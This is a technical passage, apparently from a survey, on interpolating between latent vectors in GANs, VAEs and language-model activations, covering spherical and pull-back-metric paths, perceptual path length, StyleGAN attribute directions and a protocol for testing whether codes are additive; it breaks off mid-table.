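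Training practically never draws a latent from near the origin, even though a bell curve is densest there, because that region has so little volume compared with the shell. The midpoint is closer to the origin than either endpoint, so it has a higher density but is less typical. Struski, Tabor and colleagues (2019) ran into this difference between density and typicality in *Realism Index*, which scores each latent by how its density ranks among the model's usual latents. For Gaussian latents, the formula gives a typical latent about 0.5 and our midpoint almost exactly 1, the highest possible realism. For a GAN that produced poor images near the origin, they used a score based on image features instead.

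The problem depends on the number of dimensions. In *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) trained GANs on faces with latents of various sizes and found that straight paths worked well in low dimensions but got worse as the number of dimensions grew.

However, an unfamiliar latent doesn't necessarily produce a bad image. In *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018) found that a GAN drew recognisable, if noisy, faces even at the origin of a 200-dimensional latent space, if it had been trained for long enough. They suspected that reported failures at the origin came from stopping training too early or from weak architectures. Latent vectors much longer than usual did produce unrealistic, oversaturated images.

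Mixing activations also shortens vectors in a language model, though these numbers don't carry over directly because nobody chose a distribution for the model's activations. Two activations of length r at an angle θ have a midpoint of length r cos(θ/2). Many transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, which compensates for some of the shortening. But each layer then adds its output to a shorter vector than usual, so that output has a larger relative effect.

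### Arcs, rescaling and other priors

White's remedy was spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a line:

s(t) = [sin((1−t)θ) / sin θ] A + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] B

Here θ is the angle between A and B. For two random latents in 512 dimensions, θ is almost always within a few degrees of 90°, and at 90° both coefficients at the midpoint are 0.71. The midpoint then has a length of about 22.6 again. It points in exactly the same direction as the midpoint of the straight line but is farther from the origin.

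One objection is that the arc is only a patch. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, point out that it has no theoretical guarantee. It restores the average squared length but not the full distribution of lengths. For Gaussian latents there is an exact correction, which is to divide the point on the straight line by √((1−t)² + t²). (*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) generalises corrections of this kind, which also matter for the starting noise of diffusion models.)

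In practice, arcs worked as well as exact rescaling. Agustsson and colleagues generated images from midpoints in four GANs and computed the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. Straight-line midpoints scored 4 to 17% lower than ordinary samples, while midpoints from arcs and exact rescaling matched ordinary samples. Leśniak and colleagues noticed a flaw in exact rescaling. If both endpoints are the same latent, the path should stay at that point, but the formula takes it out to 1.41 times the latent's length and back.

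Kilcher and colleagues raise a different objection, that arcs are too long and pass through images unrelated to either endpoint. Their experiments joined latents on opposite sides of the origin. This is the worst case, because the arc is 57% longer than the straight line and infinitely many arcs are equally short. For two random latents, the arc is only about 11% longer, so the objection is much weaker.

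A more serious problem here is that an arc does not preserve what the endpoints share. On a straight line the two coefficients add up to 1, so in an additive code the vector for a shared factor stays constant. On an arc they add up to cos(θ/2 − tθ)/cos(θ/2), which is 1.41 halfway between vectors at a right angle. If both of those vectors encode red, the midpoint encodes red at 1.41 times the usual strength. The equal-midpoint identity can also fail, because in an additive code the two midpoints point in the same direction but differ in length if the angles between the two pairs differ. Spherical interpolation is therefore a poor test of an additive code, though it suits random noise, where a vector's length carries little information.

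The alternative is to keep the straight line and change the latents that the model trains on. Kilcher and colleagues gave each latent a random direction and drew its length from a distribution that doesn't depend on D and produces many more short vectors than usual. Straight paths then gave smooth transitions even in high dimensions, but their midpoints tended towards the same ordinary face looking straight ahead. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2019), in *Distribution-Interpolation Trade off in Generative Models*, objected that such paths aren't informative because they all pass through the same region.

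They also proved that no distribution with a finite mean removes the mismatch entirely, unless it is a single point. Suppose the midpoint of two independent latents had the same distribution as a single latent. By the same reasoning, the average of 4, 8 or 16 latents would have that distribution too. But if the distribution has a finite mean, averages of more and more latents converge to that mean, so the distribution must be a single point. The argument doesn't apply to the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. When they trained a GAN on Cauchy latents, straight lines preserved the distribution exactly, but the occasional enormous latent produced a failed image.

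### Shortest paths under the pull-back metric

Arcs and rescaling take account only of the latents. Another approach measures distance by what happens to the output. For a generator g, a small step dz in latent space changes the image by J dz, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g at z. The squared size of the change is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. The matrix M = JᵀJ is the *pull-back metric*, and Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, use it to define the length of a path γ:

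L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

This is the total distance that the image travels as the latent moves along γ. If M is the same everywhere, the straight line is the shortest path, even if the image changes much faster in some directions than in others.

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, give a simple way to compute such a path. They place a series of points along the straight line and generate an image from each. Then they hold the first and last points fixed and adjust the others by gradient descent to reduce the sum of squared distances between neighbouring images. Squaring penalises large jumps, so the points also spread out evenly.

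Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on handwritten digits. From each of 1,000 sampled latents, they took a fixed-size step in the direction in which the image changed fastest. They then replaced the straight line between the two points with a flexible curve and minimised its energy, a squared version of the length. On average, the curve was 10.2% shorter than the line. They chose the direction to represent the worst case, so typical lines in that model may be closer to the shortest path. However, their method guarantees a shorter curve but not the shortest one, and the figure comes from one small model.

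The improvement also varied greatly from place to place. Michelis and Becker encoded the same 20 pairs of images with two different VAEs, and a line that was nearly optimal in one was often far from optimal in the other. If a comparison of two models shows one attractive path from each, the result may therefore depend more on the choice of pair than on the quality of the models.

Shao and colleagues found even less bending in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers, where straight lines came close to the shortest paths. Arvanitidis and colleagues, in contrast, found an abrupt change on a straight line between a handwritten 0 and a 1, and a smoother one on the shortest path. Part of the disagreement may lie in the metric. A VAE's decoder can output a spread as well as a mean image, and Arvanitidis and colleagues included both:

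M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The second term lengthens paths that enter regions where the decoder is uncertain. An ordinary decoder gives arbitrary spreads far from its data, so the paper substitutes one whose spread grows with distance from the training codes. The shortest paths follow the data partly because of this design choice.

Another choice is how to measure the distance between outputs. Michelis and Becker added a digit classifier after the decoder and measured distance by the classifier's probabilities. The paths then skipped several digits they had passed through before, because only a change of class now added to a path's length.

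### What each path tests

If we relabel every latent with a smooth, reversible function and build the inverse function into the generator, the new model produces exactly the same images, but straight lines in its latent space correspond to curves in the old one. Shortest paths under the pull-back metric don't change, as *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (2019) notes, and this makes them useful for measuring distances between images. But relabelling can turn an additive code into one that isn't additive, so a method whose results don't change under relabelling cannot tell the two apart. Straight lines are suitable for testing an additive code because they depend on the coordinates.

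A straight line tests whether the natural activations between A and B lie near the segment that joins them, or whether the readout still works despite the gap. A curve fitted to activations tests whether there is any orderly route from A to B. Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each answer, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. *PersonaManifold* (2026) finds a route by linking neighbouring activations and smoothing the result. The route coincides with the straight line wherever the representation manifold is flat, so the ratio of their lengths is a useful measure of how much the manifold bends.

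*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval et al., 2026) shows that all these options are shortest paths under different metrics: the ordinary metric for the straight line, one that favours the fitted curve, and the pull-back metric with the rest of the language model in place of the generator. The paper also points out that the fitted curve depends heavily on the experimenter, who has to supply the averages, put them in order, and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. A curve drawn from Monday through Tuesday to Wednesday passes through the average for Tuesday, so the model is expected to output "Tuesday" there. Its outputs between the averages are more informative. A better test is to leave Tuesday out when fitting the curve and see whether the model still outputs "Tuesday" along it.

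The pull-back path has a similar weakness. It minimises the total change in the output, so the output changes gradually along it largely because of the optimisation. Success on a curved path is therefore compatible with an additive code, a code that has no separate parts, and anything in between. If the straight line fails and the curve succeeds, the result shows that the representation is curved, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish whether it is compositional.

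### Scoring the output

A path can fail in four ways, so looking at a row of images is not enough. He and colleagues give examples of three. A path from an apple to a bed produced something like a messy sketch, which isn't a valid picture of anything. A path from a woman in an oxygen mask to a lion was not gradual, because it consisted mostly of the lion. A path from a truck to a cat should not pass through a bowl, because a bowl is not between them. The fourth failure is losing a feature that both endpoints share, which is the most relevant to composition and the easiest to overlook.

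| | For images | For text |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Compare the intermediate images with the endpoint images, using features from an image classifier | Measure how much probability goes to sensible answers and how much to anything else |
| Gradual | Measure the perceptual distance between neighbouring images, and how evenly it is spread | Do the same with the distance between successive output distributions |
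| Between the endpoints | Classify the factor that differs; its value should move steadily from A's to B's, with no third value taking over | Check the order in which the leading answers change |
| Keeps what is shared | Classify every factor the endpoints share; its value should not change | Do the same, if necessary by asking the model a second question about the shared factor |

The usual measure of validity for images is the Fréchet inception distance, which fits a bell curve to the classifier features of each set of images and computes the distance between the two curves. Because it compares whole sets, it needs many paths and cannot identify a single bad image. The Inception score can fall sharply with little visible change. For straight-line midpoints in Agustsson and colleagues' GAN trained on faces, it fell by 17%, more than for their other three GANs, yet they could hardly tell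 the paths apart by eye. For a prompt with a fixed set of answers, such as weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues kept the probability of each answer and put the remaining probability into an "other" class. A rise in "other" halfway along the path is a simple warning sign.

To measure how gradual a path is, He and colleagues compute the perceptual distance between each pair of neighbouring images (LPIPS, which compares the features that a network extracts from them). With n such steps x₁, …, xₙ, smoothness is

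S = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

It equals 1 if all the steps are the same size. If a path of ten steps has all its change in one, it equals 0.1. (Perceptual path length, a related measure, comes up in the discussion of GANs.) For text, the Hellinger distance between two output distributions p and q can replace the perceptual distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The score ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Studies of plateaus in language models often use a simpler curve, which shows how far the final activation has moved as a fraction of the total distance.

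Smoothness depends on where the experimenter samples the path. He et al. space their points unevenly to get even visual steps. This improves the animation but would hide a plateau, so a test should use evenly spaced values of t.

The last two criteria rely on classifiers, which may confidently classify images that are unlike anything in their training data, so validity should be checked first. An artificial dataset avoids this problem if the correct intermediate image is known, as in a benchmark of drawn lines that researchers have used to test autoencoders.

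The scores need to stay separate. Suppose a path from a red circle to a blue circle produces five pictures. The circle gradually becomes a purple square with slightly rounded corners, then turns blue and becomes round again.

| t | Probability of being a valid shape | Change from the previous picture | Blueness | Probability of being a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.00 | 0.99 |
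| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Every picture is a valid shape and the colour moves steadily from red to blue, but the middle picture is a square even though both endpoints are circles. The scores are 0.97 for validity and 0.20 for the shared shape, both taken at the worst point, 0.98 for smoothness, and 1 for colour. Their average of 0.79 looks respectable, but it hides the shape failure, which is the only one that bears on composition. Either the readout produced the square, or the code isn't additive.

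*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows the same pattern in a real language model, whose predictions over numbers form a bell curve. The endpoints were average activations for curves centred on 300 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. A straight path between them moved the centre to 500, as it should, but by then the curve was much wider than at either endpoint. A path fitted to the activations for curves with a standard deviation of 100 kept the standard deviation close to that value.

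### A protocol

1. Name the factors, and write down in advance what an additive code predicts for each of them.
2. Choose many sets of four inputs, each combining two values of one factor with two values of another. Keep everything else the same, and select the sets at random instead of picking attractive ones.
3. Record the activations at several layers, always at the same position. If you average, average only over inputs that share the whole combination, and balance any other features that might accompany it.
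4. Overwrite each activation completely with each of the others in its set. Continue only at layers where the output changes to match.
5. Compute the two midpoints that should coincide, and divide the distance between them by the typical distance between the endpoints.
6. Run all six straight lines in each set, with about 50 evenly spaced values of t. In a language model, use several surrounding prompts; Wurgaft and colleagues used 16.
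7. Compare the lengths of the interpolated vectors with those of natural ones. If they fall outside the usual range, run an arc or a rescaled line as well, and report both.
8. If the straight line fails, fit a curve with some values left out, and see whether the missing values appear in the right places. Make sure that the line and the curve replace the same part of the activation.
9. Score validity, gradualness, betweenness and the preservation of shared factors separately. For each, report the worst point on the path as well as the average over all paths.
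10. Repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network and on the other controls appropriate to the model.

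## Running the test on GANs

Radford and colleagues trained their GAN, DCGAN, on about three million photographs of bedrooms, chose nine random latents, and interpolated from each one to the next. In one series, a room with no window slowly gains a huge one. In another, what looks like a television turns into a window. The researchers judged that every image along the way plausibly looked like a bedroom.

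Training alone makes much of this likely. The discriminator penalises implausible bedrooms, and DCGAN draws each of the latent's 100 numbers uniformly from a fixed range. Every point on a straight line between two such latents is also within that range, so training could have drawn it. With Gaussian latents, exact rescaling gives a stronger guarantee that the image at a midpoint is, on average, as good as any other sample. Valid images on such a path show that the generator works, but not how it arranges the factors.

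The training objective doesn't favour an additive code either. Suppose the first three numbers of a Gaussian latent set age, hair length and pose, each along its own direction, and we then rotate the first two by an angle that depends on the third before the generator receives them. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of the Gaussian noise, so the new model produces the same images with the same frequencies, and no discriminator could distinguish the two models. But the direction that represents age now depends on pose, so the code is no longer additive. If real GANs have roughly additive codes, the cause must be the architecture or the optimisation.

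### Arithmetic with faces

DCGAN's other famous result is closer to a test of additivity. Radford and colleagues averaged the latents of three smiling women, subtracted the average for three women with neutral expressions, and added the average for three neutral men. The generator turned the result into a smiling man. They also made a "turn" vector by subtracting the average latent of faces looking one way from that of faces looking the other way. Adding part of this vector to random latents reliably rotated the faces. They concluded that the latent space represents pose linearly.

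The smiling man result is a rearranged equal-midpoint identity, but it is a lenient test because many latents produce smiling men and the result only had to be one of them. The arithmetic was also unstable with single faces, and Radford and colleagues didn't explain why. Vector length may be part of the reason. If A, B and C are independent latents, A − B + C is about √3 times as long as a normal latent. Averaging n latents divides the length by √n, so using averages of three gives a result of normal length. Averaging may therefore have helped by returning the latent to the region used in training, as well as by removing incidental details.

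A less famous experiment in the same work is better evidence for separate parts. Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows in generated bedrooms and found 200 feature maps (grids of activations in a convolutional layer) that helped predict where the windows were. When they switched these maps off, the generator mostly stopped drawing windows. It sometimes put doors or mirrors in their place, and image quality fell, but the layout of the room stayed similar.

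Later authors often drew stronger conclusions from the smooth paths. *GANspection* (2019) repeated both kinds of experiment and took the smooth transitions as proof that DCGAN had learned a meaningful latent space and had not memorised images. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, is more cautious and calls the arithmetic a strong hint of linear organisation. That seems about right, though the bedroom paths add little to that evidence.

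### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why a GAN's input latent z may not encode factors additively. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. If masculinity and hair length each varied along a straight direction in z, random sampling would sometimes combine high values of both, and the generator would produce long-haired men. To avoid this, the mapping from z to images has to curve so that no z produces the missing combination. A GAN that reproduces its training data faithfully therefore can't have an additive code for these two factors in z.

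StyleGAN begins with a *mapping network* of eight layers that turns z into a second latent, w. Both are vectors of 512 numbers. The rest of the generator, called the synthesis network, starts from a learned constant and has 18 layers. At each layer, a learned linear map turns w into a scale and an offset for every feature map, which together are called the layer's *style*.

The distribution of z is fixed, but the mapping network determines the distribution of w, so it can leave a gap where the long-haired men would be and keep the two directions straight. Karras and colleagues expected training to move the model towards such an arrangement because they conjectured that realistic images are easier to generate from separated factors.

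A straight line between two values of w can pass through points that the mapping network never produces, so interpolating in w doesn't guarantee valid images the way interpolating in z does.

### What perceptual path length measures

To compare the two spaces, Karras and colleagues introduced *perceptual path length*:

l = E[ d(G(p(t)), G(p(t + ε))) / ε² ]

Here p is a path between two random latents, either an arc in z or a straight line in w, and G turns a point on the path into an image. The position t is random, the step ε is 0.0001, and d is the perceptual distance between the images at t and t + ε. The score is an average over 100,000 such steps.

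Despite its name, the score is closer to an average squared speed, because d grows with the square of a small change. If an image changes at a constant speed and covers a perceptual distance L, the score is L². If the same change happens within a tenth of the path, the score is 10L². So the measure penalises plateaus and jumps as well as detours.

The table gives the main results for faces. "Ends only" means the small steps were at the two ends of the path. Separability measures how badly flat boundaries in the latent space sort the images by 40 attributes, such as sex. Lower is better in every column.

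| Generator and latent | Whole path | Ends only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional generator, z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional generator with a mapping network, z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| The same network, w | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN trained without style mixing, w | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
| StyleGAN trained with 90% style mixing, w | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The scores 412.0 and 200.5 come from two different generators. The second and third rows are more informative because they describe one network, which produces the same images whether we label them by z or by w. Its score is 896.2 in z and 324.5 in w, so path length depends as much on the coordinates as on the model. Adding the mapping network also made z much worse than it had been in the traditional generator. In w, the score is lower at the ends of the path than over the whole path, as we would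 expect if the middles of some lines cross untrained regions. In z, the two scores are almost the same.

A short path doesn't show that the factors are separate. Karras and colleagues had a reason to think it does, since features absent from both endpoints sometimes appear in the middle of a path, which violates the first prediction of an additive code, that shared factors stay fixed. Such a detour raises the score, but so do an uneven pace and endpoints that look very different. Because the score measures only how much an image changes, and not what changes, the earlier code that mixes shape with colour would do well on it, although its midpoints don't coincide. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) nevertheless describes path length as a measure of entanglement, treating smoothness and properly separated factors as the same thing.

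The last two rows of the table show that a network can become better at recombining parts while becoming less smooth. In *style mixing*, the early layers receive styles from one w and the later layers receive styles from another. This can give a face the pose, face shape and glasses of one person and the colouring of another. When Karras and colleagues used mixing for 90% of the training images, the Fréchet inception distance for images mixed from two latents improved from 8.22 to 5.11, but path length worsened from 200.5 to 234.0.

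### Training a generator to be smooth

StyleGAN2 made smoothness part of the training objective. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a penalty called *path-length regularisation*:

E[ (‖Jᵀy‖ − a)² ]

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the image with respect to w, y is an image of Gaussian noise, and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. The penalty is smallest when a step of a given size in w changes the image by the same amount, regardless of the step's direction or starting point. The pull-back metric for pixel distance is then the same everywhere, so straight lines are the shortest paths. Karras and colleagues could not simply minimise path length, because a generator that always produced the same image would have a path length of zero.

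Adding the penalty reduced path length from 158.0 to 122.5 on faces and from 981.6 to 651.2 on cars, although the cars' Fréchet inception distance rose from 2.83 to 3.43. (These path lengths use the whole image, so they aren't comparable with those in the table, which use a crop of the face.) The smoothness of a line in StyleGAN2's w is therefore partly due to the penalty. The penalty controls only how much the image changes, so a step that adds a smile to one face and darkens another's hair satisfies it if the two changes are equally large.

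Karras and colleagues added the penalty to improve image quality. Among generated images of cats, those with low path-length scores looked much more coherent than those with high scores. They suggested that during training the generator expands the regions of latent space that produce good images, which squeezes the bad images into small regions where the image changes rapidly. If they are right, a short path indicates a well-trained generator, and separate factors aren't needed to explain it.

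Two recent studies give further reasons not to infer much from the score. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) moved through both latent spaces, z and w, of a StyleGAN2 model of human irises. Image quality and identity preservation didn't differ significantly between the two, though moving through w produced the desired attribute faster. *Parameterization method of reservoir properties for ensemble-based data assimilation* (2026) reports that a StyleGAN of underground rock formations interpolates smoothly, and attributes this to training that forces the latents to be Gaussian.

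The choice of perceptual distance matters too. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared four kinds of path in StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. Straight lines in z gave ambiguous animals, warped shapes and deformed textures midway. Short vectors probably didn't cause this, because StyleGAN rescales z to a standard length before using it. Shortest paths under the features of an ordinary image classifier looked better but still had fading and sudden changes of class. Paths stayed coherent only when the classifier had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to fool it). The evidence is a set of example images, but it suggests that a path can look wrong to a person even when it is short according to an ordinary network, the kind that perceptual path length uses.

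### Directions for single attributes

Changing one attribute at a time gives a sharper test than following a path between two random faces. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) assumes that a flat boundary in latent space separates the faces that have an attribute from those that lack it. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) developed the method further in *InterFaceGAN*. They generated 500,000 faces, scored each for the attribute with a classifier, and kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They fitted a linear boundary to 70% of these. The unit vector n perpendicular to the boundary is the attribute's direction, and moving a latent z a distance α along it gives the edited latent z + αn.

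In Progressive GAN, a traditional generator without a mapping network, the boundaries correctly classified more than 95% of the clear cases held out from fitting and more than 75% of the remaining faces. Each side of a flat boundary is convex, so if glasses appeared halfway between two faces without them, the boundary would be wrong in that region. Such cases may not be rare, given the lower accuracy on the remaining faces.

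Moving a latent too far along n distorts the face. Shen and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in a million random latents lie more than 5 units from a given boundary. Yet a step of 5 units only lengthens a typical latent from 22.6 to about 23.2, which is within the usual spread, so checking the vector's length wouldn't reveal that the attribute is far outside its training range. Near the boundary, changing the gender left the person recognisable, but much further out the faces no longer looked like the same person.

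They measured this loss with a face recognition model, on a scale from 0 (same identity) to 1. In Progressive GAN, the identity change was 0.24 for a smile, 0.53 for age and 0.61 for gender. In StyleGAN's w it was 0.21, 0.28 and 0.40. Edits in w generally changed identity less than edits in z, but turning the head changed it more (0.46 in w and 0.41 in z). Some of the change is unavoidable, since a recognition model may use age and sex to tell people apart, and identity can't stay fixed while everything else about a face varies.

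Other side effects bear more directly on whether shared factors stay fixed. Moving along Progressive GAN's age direction made faces look more male as well as older, and adding glasses also made them older. The same correlations exist in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues removed the unwanted part of the age direction n₁ by subtracting its component along the gender direction n₂:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

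Faces then aged with little change of sex. The original change of sex is thus compatible with an additive code. The first direction had mixed two factors, much as White's smile vector did, so its endpoints differed in sex as well as age.

Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the prediction. In StyleGAN's z, moving a short distance along the direction for head pose worked well, but moving a long distance also changed the skin colour. If the direction had included a fixed skin-colour component, the colour should have begun to change with the first step. The late onset suggests that either the encoding is curved or the generator responds differently far from the boundary. In w, nearly all the attribute directions were at right angles, so subtracting one direction's component from another made almost no difference, yet ageing a face could still add glasses. Right angles between directions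 don't guarantee that the attributes vary separately in the images. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) reports a similar problem in StyleGAN2, where a text-guided editor that added a fringe to a man's face also changed gender-related features and make-up. The paper attributes this to training data in which most people with a fringe are women.

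### The same step in different images

In an additive code, one vector must make the same change whatever else is in the image. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, tested something close to this without attribute labels. They zoomed, shifted or recoloured copies of generated images, then searched for a single vector v such that G(z + αv) matched the edited copies. Most of the experiments used BigGAN, which generates 1,000 classes of object and takes the class as a separate input. All the classes shared one vector for each edit.

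The vector for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. Another vector turned red sports cars blue but had little effect on fire engines. Increasing the brightness made an erupting volcano dormant, whereas the Alps only changed from night to day. In each comparison, the latent moved by the same amount in the same direction, so the difference arose in the generator. The latent and the class are separate inputs and therefore additive by construction, but their effects on the image aren't independent, because how a step changes the colour depends on the class.

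Jahanian and colleagues traced the limits of these edits to the training data. Across 100 classes, how much an edit could change an attribute correlated with how much that attribute varied in the photographs of the class. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, and 0.28 and 0.39 for horizontal and vertical shifts. Image quality fell once they zoomed by more than a factor of eight or moved an object vertically by more than 150 pixels. Sometimes the image stopped changing, as when a Persian cat stopped growing at a certain size. A plateau on a GAN path can therefore mean that the training data lacked more extreme examples of an attribute, even if the generator represents that attribute separately.

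StyleGAN could turn a face green and leave the rest of the image unchanged, although the training photographs contain no naturally green faces. Producing an unseen combination is better evidence of reusable parts than a smooth path between two ordinary faces. But it didn't preserve the exact shape of objects when it shifted or zoomed them, so it hadn't separated every factor.

### Combining parts without interpolating

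In *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs*, Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021) compared interpolation with a direct way of combining images. They trained an encoder to find the latent for an image, even one with missing areas. They then encoded a rough collage, such as one living room with the windows from another pasted in, and used the generator to produce a realistic version. Over 500 samples, the results stayed closer to both sources than images generated from a weighted average of the two sources' latents. In the living room example, averaging tended to change the fireplace and sofa as well as the windows.

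An additive code predicts this result, so it need not be a failure of composition. The two rooms differ in their fireplaces and sofas as well as their windows, and the straight line blends all of these. A GAN can represent windows as a reusable part and still produce a confused picture halfway between two rooms.

Chai and colleagues also replaced one part of a face at a time and measured how much the rest of the image changed. Replacing the hair changed the rest less in StyleGAN2 than in Progressive GAN (0.140 against 0.170, where lower is better), but replacing the skin changed it more (0.248 against 0.177). Averaged over all parts, StyleGAN2 was slightly worse, at 0.105 against 0.093. StyleGAN2, which is trained with a penalty for uneven paths, therefore had no overall advantage in keeping the parts of a face independent. The two generators differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that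 smoothness makes the parts less independent.

Later work on GANs has looked for finer controls than directions in w. StyleSpace (2021), as described in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), changes the style coefficients of individual feature maps and gets more localised edits. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) examined how a StyleGAN represents four known factors of an object's appearance: gloss, artistic style, colour and illumination. It measured how much information the styles at each of 16 layers carried about one factor after accounting for the other three, and found the factors clearly separated across the layers. This separation doesn't establish additivity, because a layer can carry information about gloss in a way that depends on colour. Because the factors are known, however, the equal-midpoint identity would be easy to test.

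## Running the test on VAEs and other autoencoders

The idea that plausible midpoints reveal separated factors is older than GANs. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) expected the deeper layers of a network to separate factors such as an object's identity, pose and lighting. If a layer did this perfectly, even a large change in lighting would give a plausible picture. The activations of real pictures would then fill a flat region with few gaps, so a mixture of two would stay inside it.

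To test this, they trained two kinds of two-layer network on handwritten digits and small photographs of faces. One was a contractive autoencoder, which is penalised during training if small changes in the input greatly change the encoder's output. The other was a deep belief network, an early generative model trained one layer at a time. They paired examples with their k-th nearest neighbours, for k up to 500, and took the midpoint of each pair in pixel space, in the first layer or in the second layer. They turned the midpoints back into pictures and estimated how well sets of 500 pictures matched real ones.

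Midpoints from deeper layers matched better. Mixing the pixels of a face and its 200th-nearest neighbour produced a face with two overlapping mouths, whereas mixing their second-layer representations produced a face with one. Depth made no visible difference when a face was mixed with its nearest neighbour.

Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation than separated factors. When they added random noise to an activation instead of mixing it with another, deeper layers again gave better pictures. Random directions don't correspond to any factor, so at least part of the deeper layers' advantage must come from a readout that turns a wider range of vectors into plausible pictures. Bengio and colleagues had also predicted this, as part of the same process. They expected plausible pictures to take up more of a layer's space as the factors separate.

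Second-layer interpolations between digits of different classes almost jumped from one class to the other. This suited the paper's goal of a sampling procedure that moves quickly between classes, but the paths were valid without being gradual. A jump can also be the correct result. One of the paper's examples is a factor with two values that swaps black and white throughout an image. No valid image lies halfway between the two, so a readout that draws only valid images has to jump, even if the network stores this factor separately from all the others.

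### How the VAE objective fills the space

The VAE makes this tolerance part of its training. For each number in the code, with mean μ and spread σ, the penalty for straying from a standard bell curve is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) points out that without the penalty, the encoder would learn to make its spreads vanishingly small. The model would then be a plain autoencoder. With the penalty, each input is encoded as a cloud of codes, and the decoder must be able to reconstruct the input from anywhere in it.

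Overlapping clouds are enough to make the outputs gradual. Take a VAE that has memorised just two images, whose clouds have the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart. Where the clouds overlap, the decoder sometimes has to produce the first image and sometimes the second. Under the usual losses, its best output is an average of the two, weighted by how often each cloud produces that point. At position t on the straight line between the centres, the weight of the second image is

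w(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d/σ)²(t − ½)))

If d is 3σ, this weight rises from 10% to 90% over about half of the path. If d is 10σ, the same rise takes about 4% of the path. So the model with d = 3σ cross-fades and the model with d = 10σ has two plateaus with a jump between them, although both have only memorised. A VAE that memorises can therefore lack the abrupt switch that Hyland and colleagues expected from such a model. The cross-fade would still fail on validity, because it superimposes two pictures.

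### A task with a known answer

Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, replaced judgement by eye with a task where the correct intermediate image is known. Each 32-by-32-pixel image shows a single 16-pixel line running outwards from the centre. Only the line's angle varies between images. A perfect interpolation rotates the line from the first angle to the second at constant speed, in the shorter direction.

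To score a path of N images, they matched each image to the most similar one in a large set of true lines. *Mean Distance* is the average cosine distance between the images and their matches, so it measures validity. *Smoothness* uses the matched angles Λ₁, …, Λ_N:

max(Λₙ₊₁ − Λₙ) / |Λ_N − Λ₁| − 1/(N − 1)

This is 0 if the line turns at constant speed and close to 1 if the whole change happens in a single step. Lower values are better, despite the name.

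They also proposed a way to train for good paths, called adversarially constrained autoencoder interpolation (ACAI). It mixes the codes of two images in the proportions 1 − α and α, with α between 0 and 0.5, and decodes the mixture into an image x̂_α. A second network, the critic, estimates α from this image alone. The critic trains to make its estimate d(x̂_α) accurate and to output 0 for ordinary images. Meanwhile, the autoencoder trains to reduce

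‖x − x̂‖² + λ d(x̂_α)²

where x̂ is the reconstruction of a real image x, and λ is 0.5. The second term is small when the critic can't distinguish a mixture from the reconstruction of a single image.

The critic rewards validity but not gradual change. An autoencoder could fool it almost everywhere by producing the first image for half the path and the second for the rest. Berthelot and colleagues found it hard to put gradual change into the objective, because that requires a definition of similarity in meaning, but their paths were gradual in practice.

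Berthelot and colleagues compared seven autoencoders with the same basic encoder and decoder and latents of 64 numbers:

| Autoencoder | What is different about its training | Mean Distance (× 10⁻³) | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing beyond reconstruction | 6.88 | 0.44 |
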